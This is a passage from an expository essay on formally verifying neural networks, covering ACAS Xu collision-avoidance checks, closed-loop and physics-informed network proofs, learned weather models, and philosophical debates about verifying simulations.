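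Katz and colleagues judged the first of the two failures acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The second was a real error, because the network's output did not match the table, and they planned to retrain the network.

Verifiers have since become much faster. Katz and colleagues needed about 110 hours to prove one of the ten properties on 41 networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition still used this benchmark, with 186 queries and a limit of 116 seconds per query. The winner of the 2025 competition had already settled all 186.

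But the properties cover only small parts of the input space. The requirement to turn when an intruder is just ahead seems closest to the system's purpose. Its formal version applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. They will meet in less than a second, in which a strong turn moves the drone sideways by only about 22 feet. Aircraft at the same altitude have a near collision if they come within 500 feet, so the required turn comes far too late to prevent one. A proof of the property shows that the network always gives a warning in this region, but not that the warning prevents a near collision.

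Katz and colleagues did not present the ten properties as sufficient for safety. They left it to future work to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

### Working backwards from a collision

Each of the ten properties concerns a single run of a network, so engineers call testing them an open-loop check. In flight, an advisory changes the drone's course, which changes the next input and so the next advisory. A closed-loop check follows this cycle, so it needs a model of how the aircraft move.

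Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, made assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the drone follows each advisory instantly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They also rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, so that any region contains only finitely many possible inputs. They then worked backwards:

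1. Divide all near collisions into small groups. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 4 positions, 11 drone speeds, 12 intruder speeds and 240 headings. Five previous advisories and two kinds of vertical motion bring the total to 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the last advisory.
3. Run the networks on every rounded input in that earlier region, and keep only those that produce the advisory.
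4. Repeat from the inputs that remain. If none are left, no encounter can end in this group of near collisions. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range, the search has found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision.
5. Replay that encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft stay apart, use finer rounding and search again.

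This method only has to run the networks, so unlike most verifiers it doesn't depend on their size or type of layer.

### The collisions it found

The search usually took less than a minute to find a near collision that also occurred with the original networks. In one case, the intruder approached at 1,113 feet per second while the drone flew at 140. The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the drone was too slow to get clear.

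In a more worrying case, an intruder came from behind at 1,100 feet per second (about 750 miles per hour) while the drone flew at 114 feet per second. Given Bak and Tran's starting positions, the two aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if neither had turned. But the system advised right turns for 54 seconds, which brought the drone back into the intruder's path and within 254 feet of it.

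None of the ten properties applies at any moment of either encounter, because each one requires different speeds, headings or altitudes. Networks that met all ten could therefore still have caused both near collisions. It would also be hard to write a property of a single run that excludes the second case, since a slight right turn with the intruder ten miles away is not obviously wrong and became dangerous through repetition.

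In a third case, with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the near collision, as the intruder passed directly behind the drone. At that point its measured direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, which Bak and Tran think probably caused the near collision. An ordinary robustness query would not compare inputs on either side of the jump, because they are at opposite ends of the numerical range even though the real situations are almost identical.

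Bak and Tran then restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved that the rounded system was safe. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. They found that the original networks allowed a near collision at 964 feet per second, just below this range.

The proof applies only if the deployed system rounds its inputs the same way. It also checks for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying towards each other can get more than 2,000 feet closer in that time, so they could enter and leave the danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time.

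They also tried random simulation, with 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each kind of vertical motion. A batch produced 17.07 near collisions on average when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when they started at different altitudes and converged, so most batches of the second kind would contain none. Even at equal altitude, no simulated near collision involved a drone flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882.

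### Who is to blame?

The networks compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so the near collisions do not show that a deployed system is unsafe. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) similarly describes two related sets of open-source networks, HCAS and VCAS, as proofs of concept.

Bak and Tran also did not show that compression caused the problem, because they did not run the same encounters with the original table, which may have given the same bad advice. Nobody had shown the table to be safe, and in simulations by Julian and colleagues it led to near collisions about as often as the networks did. Those simulations included sensor noise, so they can't show whether the table would fail under ideal conditions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) cites earlier work that looked for encounters in which ACAS X has a near collision and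 TCAS does not.

The model assumed ideal conditions, so noise, slow pilots and unpredictable intruders cannot explain these failures. The failures are rare, occurring in about one in 88,000 random encounters at equal altitude. Many involve a very fast intruder and a slow drone, but those speeds are within the range for which the networks were trained. A system can also reduce collisions overall while causing some that would not otherwise have happened, and an average collision rate does not reveal this.

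### What closed-loop tools can handle

Most closed-loop tools work forwards. They start with a region of possible states, bound the network's output, calculate where the system could be at the next step, and repeat. Any looseness in the bounds carries over to the next step, so the error compounds.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, combined bounds from verifiers with this kind of analysis to prove that simpler networks inspired by ACAS X were safe. Even with both aircraft's speeds fixed, the analysis for horizontal turns took 227 hours of processor time, according to Bak and Tran. Bak and Tran's method took about a minute at the same speeds on the larger ACAS Xu networks, though its proof covers only the rounded system.

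An annual competition tracks the progress of such tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools and 12 benchmarks, including cruise control, a small drone and an inverted pendulum. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The proofs usually cover a small region of starting states and a short time, such as five seconds of driving or two seconds of flight. The tools proved or refuted most of the benchmarks they attempted, but none has solved a spacecraft-docking problem whose speed limit depends nonlinearly on distance. Apart from some gains in speed, the results were almost the same as in 2025.

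Training can make these proofs easier. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller that steers a robot past an obstacle when it was trained the usual way, on single points, and 2.3 seconds when it was trained on whole regions of states.

The 12 benchmarks don't include the full ACAS Xu system. The closest is VerticalCAS, which advises a pilot to climb or descend. At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below and the pilot is descending at one of four rates. When the pilot responds to each advisory with a mid-range acceleration, the tools proved the requirement for the two slowest rates and refuted it for the other two. With the worst allowed response, they could prove it only for the slowest.

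The requirement is that the altitude gap stays above 100 feet for the first ten seconds, when the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting. Refuting it therefore doesn't demonstrate a near collision, so even a closed-loop check can test something other than whether the system prevents collisions.

The result also depends on how the system around the network is modeled. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller works when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as responding continuously, and it found that the same network fails.

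### Deriving the property from the goal

An open-loop property can guarantee safe behaviour if someone first proves it sufficient. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, do this with a set of permitted actions called a control envelope. Their running example is cruise control, and a simplified version shows the idea.

Suppose a car is closing on the one in front at v = 10 metres per second, and its brakes can reduce that speed by B = 5 metres per second every second. It needs v²/(2B) = 10 metres to stop closing the gap. We can call a state recoverable if the gap is larger than this distance. If the controller acts once a second, coasting uses up 10 metres before it can next brake, so it has to brake now unless the gap is more than 20 metres.

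The property to verify is that in every recoverable state, the network chooses an action that leads to another recoverable state. If this is true and the car starts in a recoverable state, it never hits the one in front, however long the journey. A verifier only has to check the property for a single run of the network, because the argument above already covers repeated decisions. The formula contains v², which most verifiers can't handle, so Teuber and colleagues built a tool that breaks such queries into linear ones. They used it to prove some vertical collision-avoidance scenarios safe for unlimited time and to map the unsafe states in others.

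The ten ACAS Xu properties describe sensible advice in particular situations, but nobody has proved that giving this advice in those situations keeps aircraft apart. To prove this, engineers need equations for how the aircraft move, which physics provides.

Even a derived property is only a partial specification. A car that always brakes as hard as it can would satisfy the cruise-control property but be impractical to drive.

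## When can a network be checked against a full specification?

A few kinds of network have a specification that determines, or nearly determines, the correct output for every input. These include networks that copy a slower program, solve a known equation, or estimate a camera's position in a scene described by a formula. A verifier can then bound the network's error directly, but the guarantee is only as reliable as the program, equation or formula that defines the correct outputs.

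### Copying another function

Engineers often shrink a large network so that it runs faster or on a cheaper computer. The original then serves as a reference for the smaller one. In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, Xiang and Shao (2022) bound the difference between the outputs of two such networks. They join the networks side by side and subtract one output from the other, much as a verifier does to compare two runs of one network, but here both networks receive the same input. If one network has fewer layers, they add layers that pass its values on unchanged.

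The formula 2x₂ is a simpler replacement for the small network from the earlier sections, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If x₁ runs from 0.1 to 0.5 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3, the two agree whenever x₁ ≥ x₂ and otherwise differ by x₂ − x₁, which is at most 0.2. On these inputs, the formula therefore meets a full specification, "compute f", with a tolerance of 0.2.

Such a bound also lets engineers verify the smaller network in place of the larger one. If the smaller network's output is always at least 0.5 and the two networks' outputs never differ by more than 0.2, the larger network's output is always at least 0.3. Xiang and Shao used this approach to speed up verifying the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

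When a network outputs scores, a small error in them can change its decision. If each score can be off by up to 0.2, the top two options can swap places whenever their scores are within 0.4 of each other. A bound on the difference between the ACAS Xu networks and their original table would therefore guarantee the same advice only where the table's best score beats the next best by more than twice the bound, and it would not show that the table's advice is safe.

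A database index has a more trustworthy reference, because the sorted list of records gives the correct position of each one. In the learned-index benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, the specification pairs each range of keys with a range of positions, and the predicted position of every key must fall in the paired range. If the prediction is never more than 100 places off, the database has to search at most 201 places. When someone adds records, the correct positions change and the proof no longer applies.

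### Solving a known equation

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) represents the solution of a differential equation. For heat in a rod, it takes a position and a time and returns a temperature. Since the network is a formula, a computer can calculate its derivatives and substitute them into the equation. The residual is the difference between the two sides after this substitution. Training makes the residual small at a sample of points, so it needs no examples of correct temperatures.

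A small residual does not always mean a small error. Suppose a network û approximates the solution u of the equation u′ = −u. It starts at the correct value, and its residual r = û′ + û never exceeds δ in size. Subtracting the true equation shows that the error E = û − u obeys

E′ = −E + r, so |E(t)| ≤ δ(1 − exp(−t))

The error therefore never exceeds δ. For the equation u′ = u, the same steps give

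E′ = E + r, so |E(t)| ≤ δ(exp(t) − 1)

Earlier errors shrink under the first equation but grow under the second, for which the limit at time 10 is about 22,000δ. With δ = 0.001, that limit is 22. This is only 0.1% of the true value at time 10 if u starts at 1, but if u starts at 0, the true value is still 0.

To use either bound, we need to know that the residual is small everywhere, not just at the sampled points. Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, show how sampling can fail, using the equation f(x) = 0 for x between 0 and 1. For any set of evenly spaced points, they construct a function that is zero at all of them but equals 1 almost everywhere in between.

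Similarly, in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023) tested a published PINN for the spread of pollutants in groundwater. The largest squared residual was 0.0011 among 10,000 random points and 21.09 among a million.

Their tool, ∂-CROWN, bounds the residual over the whole domain by extending linear bound propagation from a network's output to its derivatives. By the chain rule, these derivatives depend on the weights and on the slope of each neuron's activation function, so ∂-CROWN bounds each slope above and below with straight lines. It combines the bounds on all the derivatives into bounds on the residual, then splits the domain where the residual's bounds are furthest from its sampled values. The table shows the largest squared residual for four networks.

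| Equation | 10,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples | Proved limit | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (fluid flow) | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger (quantum mechanics) | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn (separating alloys) | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption (groundwater) | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The proofs ran on a laptop. The networks have at most eight hidden layers and 100 neurons per layer, and the first three took 13 to 24 minutes to train.

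Eiras and colleagues say that their method gives no formal guarantee about the error in the solution. That error can differ greatly from the residual. For the Allen–Cahn network, the average error was only 0.0079, although the squared residual exceeds 10 somewhere.

### From the residual to the error

Mukherjee and colleagues turn a proved limit R on the residual into a limit on the error:

error ≤ C · R

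The constant C measures how strongly the equation can amplify a disturbance. Errors at the start and at the boundary add further terms.

Poisson's equation, which describes steady temperatures among other things, shows where C comes from. On a square with sides of length 1, compare the error with the curve R·x(1 − x)/2. The curve's second derivative is −R everywhere, so the error can never rise above it by more than the largest error on the boundary. The curve's highest value is R/8, which gives

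error ≤ R/8 + largest boundary error

Mukherjee and colleagues proved that the residual is at most 0.0321 and the boundary error at most 0.0000174, so the network's error is at most about 0.0040. Its actual error was 0.0018.

The next table compares their proved limits with the errors measured against exact or numerical solutions. Some rows give the largest error and others a kind of average, so the rows cannot be compared with each other.

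| Equation | Proved limit | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.0040 | 0.0018 |
| Wave | 0.00047 | 0.00025 |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| Elastic solid | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Van der Pol oscillator, μ = 1 | 0.017 | 0.0003 |
| Van der Pol oscillator, μ = 5 | 0.23 | 0.0012 |

For the first four equations, the limit is about 1.5 to 2.2 times the measured error. For the oscillator, it is 54 times the measured error when μ is 1 and 190 times when μ is 5, although the time interval runs only from 0 to 1.

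*Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) avoids the constant C by training two extra networks that stay just below and just above the approximate solution. If the true equation is u′ = F(t, u), the lower function must start at or below the correct initial value, and its derivative must never exceed F evaluated at that function. The upper function must satisfy the reverse inequalities. The true solution then lies between them. A separate program checks these conditions with interval arithmetic, rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the proof accounts for floating-point errors. So far, Tanaka and Yatabe have tested the method on three equations whose only independent variable is time.

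Mathematicians also use such proofs. According to *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025), Ganeshram and colleagues bounded the residual of a trained PINN while studying whether solutions of the Euler equations for fluid flow can blow up.

These results are the closest that networks come to the checks in scientific computing, but they correspond to solution verification rather than code verification. An ordinary PINN solves one problem with one set of starting conditions, so a new problem needs a new network and a new proof. The method also assumes that the equation has only one solution. If it has two, both have a residual of zero, so the residual cannot distinguish the intended one from the other. As with any simulation, the equation itself may not describe the world accurately.

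### Meeting constraints without finding the best answer

Grid operators repeatedly solve an optimisation problem called AC optimal power flow to find how much each power station should produce so that everyone gets electricity at the lowest cost. Solving it takes time, so some researchers train neural networks to predict the answer.

A benchmark in Kaulen and colleagues' report checks whether the predictions obey four kinds of constraint:

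- The power flowing into each point of the grid matches the power flowing out.
- No line carries more power than it can handle.
- Every generator stays within its limits.
- Every voltage stays within its limits.

The benchmark extends the network with a component that calculates how badly a prediction violates each constraint. The verifier then tries to prove that the worst violation stays below a threshold for every demand pattern near a given one.

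The four constraints do not include cost, so a prediction can satisfy them all and still be a poor answer. Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts. Station A charges €20 per megawatt-hour, station B charges €50, and each can supply up to 80 megawatts. The town could meet every constraint by taking 80 megawatts from A and 20 from B, at €2,600 an hour, or by taking 20 from A and 80 from B, at €4,400 an hour.

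To exclude the second plan, we need a lower limit on the cost of any plan. If A supplies a megawatts, B supplies 100 − a, and the cost is 5,000 − 30a. Since a is at most 80, no plan costs less than €2,600. A verifier could then check that the cost of the network's plan is always within, say, 1% of this minimum. For a real grid, the minimum changes with demand and is much harder to calculate because the flow equations contain sines and cosines.

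### Certificates for controllers

To prove that a controller steers a system to a target, engineers can find a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every path the controlled system takes. The energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction is one example. As in the cruise-control example, a verifier only has to check what happens next from each state.

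One of the benchmarks, LSNC-ReLU, applies this to a drone moving in two dimensions. The controller and V are both small networks, and each query is to prove the condition on a ring of states where V lies between two values. Together, the proofs guarantee stability only if the rings leave no gaps. A third network, trained to approximate the physics, models the drone's motion so that the whole problem contains only ReLUs. The proofs are therefore about this approximation, and they apply to the physical equations only if someone also bounds its error.

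Another benchmark, cersyve, covers the whole bounded state space of nine control tasks with two to six state variables. A certificate network marks some states as safe. The verifier has to prove that no marked state breaks the safety constraint and that the controller never moves the system from a marked state to an unmarked one. A certificate that marked no states would pass, so the usefulness of a certificate depends on how many states it marks.

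*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) shows how to get from a valid certificate to a correct solution. If each state x has a running cost ω(x), and V is the total cost of travelling from x to the target, then V must fall at exactly the rate ω(x) along every path.

For example, let x′ = −x and ω(x) = x². The correct total cost is V = x²/2. The function x² also falls along every path, so it proves that the system is stable, but it is twice the correct cost. A condition that V falls fast enough accepts both functions. Liu's stricter condition limits the residual in both directions:

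|residual| ≤ ε · ω(x) implies |V̂ − V| ≤ ε · V

where V̂ is the network's approximation. The limit has to shrink near the target along with ω. The system approaches the target forever without quite reaching it, so even tiny residuals could add up to an infinite error under a fixed limit.

Liu proves a similar result for the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which describes the lowest possible cost of controlling a system. If the size of the residual is at most a fraction ε of the state-dependent part of the running cost, the resulting controller's cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most a fraction 2ε/(1 − ε), or 10.5% for ε = 0.05. A one-sided bound on the residual would show only that the controller is stable. Both results assume that the equations of motion are correct.

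### Specifying what a camera sees

Some images, unlike photographs of dogs, come from a process that people can describe. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard consider a camera photographing a simple computer-generated road. A network estimates the camera's sideways position and angle from the image. The true position and angle, together with a formula for the camera, determine the image, so the correct answer for each image is known.

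Their method, Tiler, works as follows:

1. Divide all the positions, from −40 to 40 units, and all the angles, from −60 to 60 degrees, into cells that are 0.1 wide in each direction. This gives 960,000 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate the range of values that every pixel can take.
3. Use a verifier to bound the network's output for all images within those ranges.
4. Compare the output with the true position and angle.

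For example, if a cell covers positions from 10.0 to 10.1 and the network's output lies between 9.4 and 10.9, the error is at most 0.9.

Across all cells, the proved limits on the error were 12.66 units for position and 7.13 degrees for angle. Sampling found errors of up to 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees, so the limits are not far above the true maximum. This check would also detect a constant network, since one that always output position 0 would have an error of 40 units at the edge of the range.

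A tolerance of 12.66 units is loose, at about 16% of the whole range. The proof also covers only the modelled road, so Yang and Rinard store the pixel ranges and flag any new image that falls outside all of them. Their detector accepted all 1,000 images from the model, and rejected all 1,000 with added noise and all 1,000 of a wider road. It would probably also reject most photographs from a real camera, unless the model included that camera's noise and everything else that might appear on the road.

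When nobody has a formula for the scene, engineers can train a network to generate the images. One of the competition's benchmarks does this for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. The generator turns the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers for changes in the surroundings, into a camera image for the controller. The verifier then handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

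The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not cover fog if the generator never learned to draw it. The generator can also make the same mistake as the network it is meant to test. In the benchmark with pictures of cars, the generator and the network that estimates distance come from the same training process. If both treat a car at 20 metres as one at 15, they agree and the check passes.

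MetaRoom calculates its images from a dense three-dimensional point map of a room. Its specification therefore depends on measured geometry instead of a learned generator, but each map describes only one room.

### Learned weather models

The atmosphere follows known equations, and conventional forecasting programs solve an approximate version of them on a grid. Learned weather models such as Pangu-Weather are instead trained on reconstructions of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, report that these models' forecasts rival those of conventional programs.

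Bounding the residual would be difficult here because Pangu-Weather gives the state of the atmosphere at 13 pressure levels and in steps of at least an hour, which is too coarse to calculate the derivatives accurately. Clouds and other small-scale processes also need their own approximations. Even a good bound on the residual would soon become useless because the atmosphere amplifies small errors. If errors doubled every two days, they would grow 32-fold in ten days and about 33,000-fold in thirty.

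Hakim and Masanam instead tested whether Pangu-Weather responds to disturbances as physics predicts. They expected it to fail, with a local disturbance immediately affecting the whole globe, since nothing in its training prevents this. To isolate the effect of a disturbance, they started from the average weather x̄ for a season and corrected each step of the model N:

new state = N(x) − (N(x̄) − x̄)

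Without a disturbance, x equals x̄ and the weather never changes. Any change must therefore come from the disturbance.

| Disturbance | Response |
|---|---|
| Weak, steady heating in the tropics | Waves spread gradually to higher latitudes over 20 days |
| A trough of low pressure over the western North Pacific | Storms developed and moved east, with small polar storms behind them |
| A pressure disturbance at mid-height, with no wind | Wind blew inward, then turned to flow around the centre within about six hours |
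| A weak low-pressure area in the tropical Atlantic | It became a hurricane if it was stronger than about 5 hectopascals, but died away without moisture |

All four responses agree at least qualitatively with theory and observation. The third is especially convincing because real weather rarely contains such an unbalanced state, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answer. But Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments subjectively and did not run the same ones on a conventional program. They also found sudden jumps in the rate of change where the forecast switched between versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps.

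Other tests have exposed errors in learned weather models. Selz and Craig (2023, cited in *ExtremePhysBench*, 2026) found that very small disturbances grow much too slowly in one such model. Anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that good enough measurements would let forecasters predict the weather arbitrarily far ahead. Another model, trained without the strongest hurricanes, could not forecast them accurately, according to *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (cited in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, 2026).

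Researchers are now building some physics into the models and testing them more systematically. In 2025, Subramaniam and colleagues imposed hydrostatic balance, under which the pressure at each height supports the weight of the air above. In 2026, Kasteleyn and colleagues published a framework for measuring physical consistency, and *ExtremePhysBench* examines the physical structure of extreme-weather forecasts.

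None of these tests limits how wrong a forecast can be. Forecasters can measure the error for ordinary weather a few days later, so physical tests matter most for events too rare to check forecasts this way, such as a hurricane stronger than any in the training data.

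## Are simulations really verified against their equations?

A conventional climate model, unlike a learned weather model, starts from known equations, but its makers also adjust it to match observations. This complicates the comparison between simulations and networks, which depends on engineers being able to check a simulation against its equations. Philosophers of science disagree about the extent to which engineers can do this.

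### Equations and code that change together

On the standard view, verification is a mathematical step that comes first, and validation is a separate comparison with the world. The philosophers Frigg and Reiss used this division in 2009 to argue that simulations raise no new philosophical problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that the accuracy of the computer's solutions is a purely mathematical question, and that the choice of equations raises the same questions as in any other scientific model.

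According to Jebeile and Ardourel's *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, the philosopher Eric Winsberg objects that when the equations are complex and nonlinear, modellers can seldom complete the mathematical step of proving that the output is close to the true solution. In his view, they instead judge the equations and code together, by how well the results fit theory, physical intuition and known data. Sometimes they choose equations that cancel out discretisation errors.

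For example, suppose wind carries smoke along at 1 metre per second, and the smoke also spreads with a diffusion coefficient of 10 square metres per second. A common first-order scheme adds extra spreading. With very small time steps, the added diffusion coefficient is half the wind speed times the grid spacing, which is 5 on a 10-metre grid. A modeller who doesn't know the real coefficient adjusts the one in the equation until the simulated smoke matches observations, and settles on 5 instead of 10. The results look right because the error in the equation's coefficient cancels the error introduced by the scheme.

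Halving the grid spacing cuts the extra spreading to 2.5, so the total falls from 10 to 7.5. The program now solves its equation more accurately, but its results match the observations less well. It would pass an order-of-accuracy test because it converges to its equation at the expected rate. Refining the grid reveals the problem here, but doing so may take too much computing time for a large model.

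Lenhard (2018), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, argues that such adjustments make it hard to test the parts of a simulation separately. Modellers must set the parameters before they can run the program, and they often do so by comparing results with data. He concludes that verification cannot come first. Jebeile and Ardourel reply that once the values are fixed, modellers can carry out the two checks separately. In the smoke example, they could keep the coefficient at 5, refine the grid to measure the numerical error, and only then compare the results with observations.

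### Which part is to blame?

The Duhem problem is that no experiment tests a hypothesis on its own. A failed prediction might mean that the hypothesis is false or that an instrument was faulty. Pronskikh (2019), in *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, applies this to software, where a simulation's failure to match the world does not show whether the code or the model is wrong.

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that the problem is especially severe for global climate models. These models combine sub-models of the air, oceans, ice and land. They also contain parameterizations, which are simplified formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as those inside clouds. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, identifies three reasons behind their argument:

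- The sub-models affect one another throughout a run, so testing each one alone does not show how they behave together.
- Programmers add quick fixes that improve the current model but that nobody fully understands.
- Later parts come to depend on earlier ones, which makes the earlier ones hard to replace.

Suppose a new cloud formula alone warms a model by 0.5 degrees, new data on airborne particles alone have no effect, and the two together warm it by 1.5 degrees. One degree comes from the combination, and there is no obvious way to divide that degree between the two changes.

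O'Loughlin replies that climate scientists do trace errors to their sources. When a model at the American National Center for Atmospheric Research came out too warm with new emissions data, scientists ran it nearly 300 times with different settings. They found that the main cause was the part of the model that produces clouds, which responds to airborne particles. O'Loughlin notes that Lenhard and Winsberg themselves accept that modellers had tracked down some errors.

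The 300 runs are good evidence that diagnosis is possible, but they also show how much work it can take. *Fixing High ECS Models* (2022) considers another difficult case, in which several recent models fell outside the consensus range for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

### Testing the parts before the whole

Pronskikh's remedy is to test models of basic processes first and then leave them alone. In outline, his procedure has five steps:

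1. Model a basic process, such as a particle hitting an atomic nucleus, and check the code against exact solutions or independent programs.
2. Compare the results with data on that process.
3. Put the model, unchanged, into a model of a larger system, such as a collimator, the part of a particle accelerator that absorbs stray particles.
4. Check the new code, and compare its results with separate data on the larger system.
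5. If they disagree, change only the larger model.

A modeller could adjust the model of the nucleus to predict the heating of one collimator more accurately. Pronskikh warns that the simulation might then fail for other particles, energies or materials.

The same rule would help with the smoke. If the modeller measured the diffusion coefficient in a separate experiment and kept it at 10, the coarse grid would give a total of 15. The simulation would no longer match the observations, and refining the grid would show that the discretisation caused the mismatch.

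Pronskikh admits that this separation is not always practical and may give a worse fit to the available data. He also accepts that exact solutions are generally unavailable for the larger system, so engineers validate such programs rather than verify them in the conventional sense. He thereby concedes much of Winsberg's point. He recommends simulating the same system with at least two different models. Agreement between them is useful evidence, but it is weaker if they share code or assumptions, as neural network verifiers do when they rely on the same library.

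### Tests of large programs are samples

Even when engineers verify a large program, they can test only a small part of what it might do. A program with 20 on-off options has 1,048,576 possible combinations, and each test with a manufactured solution covers only one. Benchmark cases also cover only a few inputs. Checking that a program conserves energy isn't enough either, because it can do so and still be wrong, as the AI-written cosmology program was at one stage.

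Jebeile and Ardourel place more hope in formal methods, which use logic to prove properties of software. Their main example is ADCIRC, a program that the US Army Corps of Engineers uses to predict flooding from hurricanes. It divides the land and sea into a mesh of more than 1.2 million triangles. Baugh and Altuntas used the tool Alloy to check every possible mesh up to a chosen size for certain faults, such as two regions that meet at only one point. The check took less than a minute on a laptop.

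The check proves a narrow property, and only for meshes up to that size. A program could use a well-formed mesh and still predict no flooding anywhere. Jebeile and Ardourel also cite a proof that 132,000 lines of flight-control software for the Airbus A340 contain no run-time errors, but software without such errors can still steer a plane badly. Formal methods can therefore separate some verification from validation, but these examples do not show that a program's output is close to the solution of its equations.

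Jebeile and Ardourel conclude that the answer depends on the field. Verification and validation are easier to separate in safety-critical engineering than in climate science. They quote Winsberg, who conceded in 2018 that the standard framework "is actually more or less applicable" in some engineering. He mentions simulations that assure the safety of nuclear weapons.

### What the equations still add

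A few tests of an equation solver nevertheless support a broader conclusion than a few tests of a network. A simple solver applies the same formula at almost every grid point. On a grid of 129 by 129 points, a test with one manufactured solution applies that formula about 16,000 times per step, so a mistake in it is likely to show up. An image classifier has no comparable short formula that determines the correct label for every image.

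Mathematicians can also prove that some methods converge for a whole class of problems. By the Lax theorem, a linear finite-difference scheme converges to the true solution if it is consistent and stable. Jebeile and Ardourel describe a method as consistent if its error in one step vanishes as the steps in space and time shrink, and stable if its output stays within fixed limits. Engineers still have to test whether the code implements the method, but they do not have to infer convergence from examples alone.

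Equations also let engineers estimate an error without knowing the right answer. Suppose a second-order program predicts a temperature of 20.40 degrees, and halving the grid spacing changes this to 20.10. The coarse error should be four times the fine one, so

remaining error ≈ (20.40 − 20.10) / (4 − 1) = 0.10

The true solution of the equation is therefore about 20.00. If a small network predicted 20.40 and a larger one 20.10, we could not infer that the right answer is about 20.00. Larger networks often have a lower average error, but no theorem gives the rate at which the prediction for a given input approaches the right answer.

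The best reply to this argument is that complex simulations lose much of the advantage. A cloud parameterization represents processes too small for the grid to resolve, so a finer grid changes what it has to represent. Modellers may then have to adjust it again, in which case successive grids no longer approximate one fixed set of equations. Some networks, meanwhile, share the advantage of having a known equation. In 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues proved bounds on the errors of networks that solve differential equations, although those proofs do not predict how quickly further training would reduce the errors.

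### Does opacity make networks different?

Another argument is that people can understand simulations in a way they cannot understand networks. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to someone who does not know everything about it that matters for judging its results. Boge and Grünke use this idea in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon* to compare the simulations and networks used in particle physics.

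The simulations for ATLAS, an experiment at the CERN laboratory, can involve about a million lines of code, too many for one person to review. Boge and Grünke attribute the simulations' opacity to this complexity, and think physicists largely overcome it by dividing up the work, documenting the code and testing the parts separately and together. People wrote each part for a purpose, usually to represent some piece of physics.

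Training makes deep learning models more opaque, because an algorithm adjusts the weights over many thousands of steps and no researcher chooses the individual changes. In principle, someone with unlimited time could still follow every step.

Boge and Grünke are more worried about what they call model-opacity. Even a complete record of the training might not reveal which features of the world the network relies on. They describe how the physicist Chang and co-workers tried to find out how a network recognised signs of a hypothetical particle. The researchers reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer helped to distinguish it from the background. In one version of the test, the network then did no better than guessing, so it must have relied on mass. In another, it still did better than guessing until the researchers also removed information about the angles at which particles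 emerged.

This worked because the researchers already knew which variables to try. For an unexpected phenomenon, there may be no systematic way to get from the network's output to an explanation. Boge and Grünke speculate that this limit is fundamental but leave the question open. *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science* (Grünke 2022) similarly argues that opacity is no problem in principle for learning from simulations, but that model-opacity might be fundamental in machine learning.

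Boge and Grünke themselves reply that all of these forms of opacity have counterparts in science done without computers. Researchers routinely rely on instruments and proofs they do not fully understand. Richard Feynman, for example, said that he had never thoroughly understood Freeman Dyson's proofs justifying Feynman diagrams.

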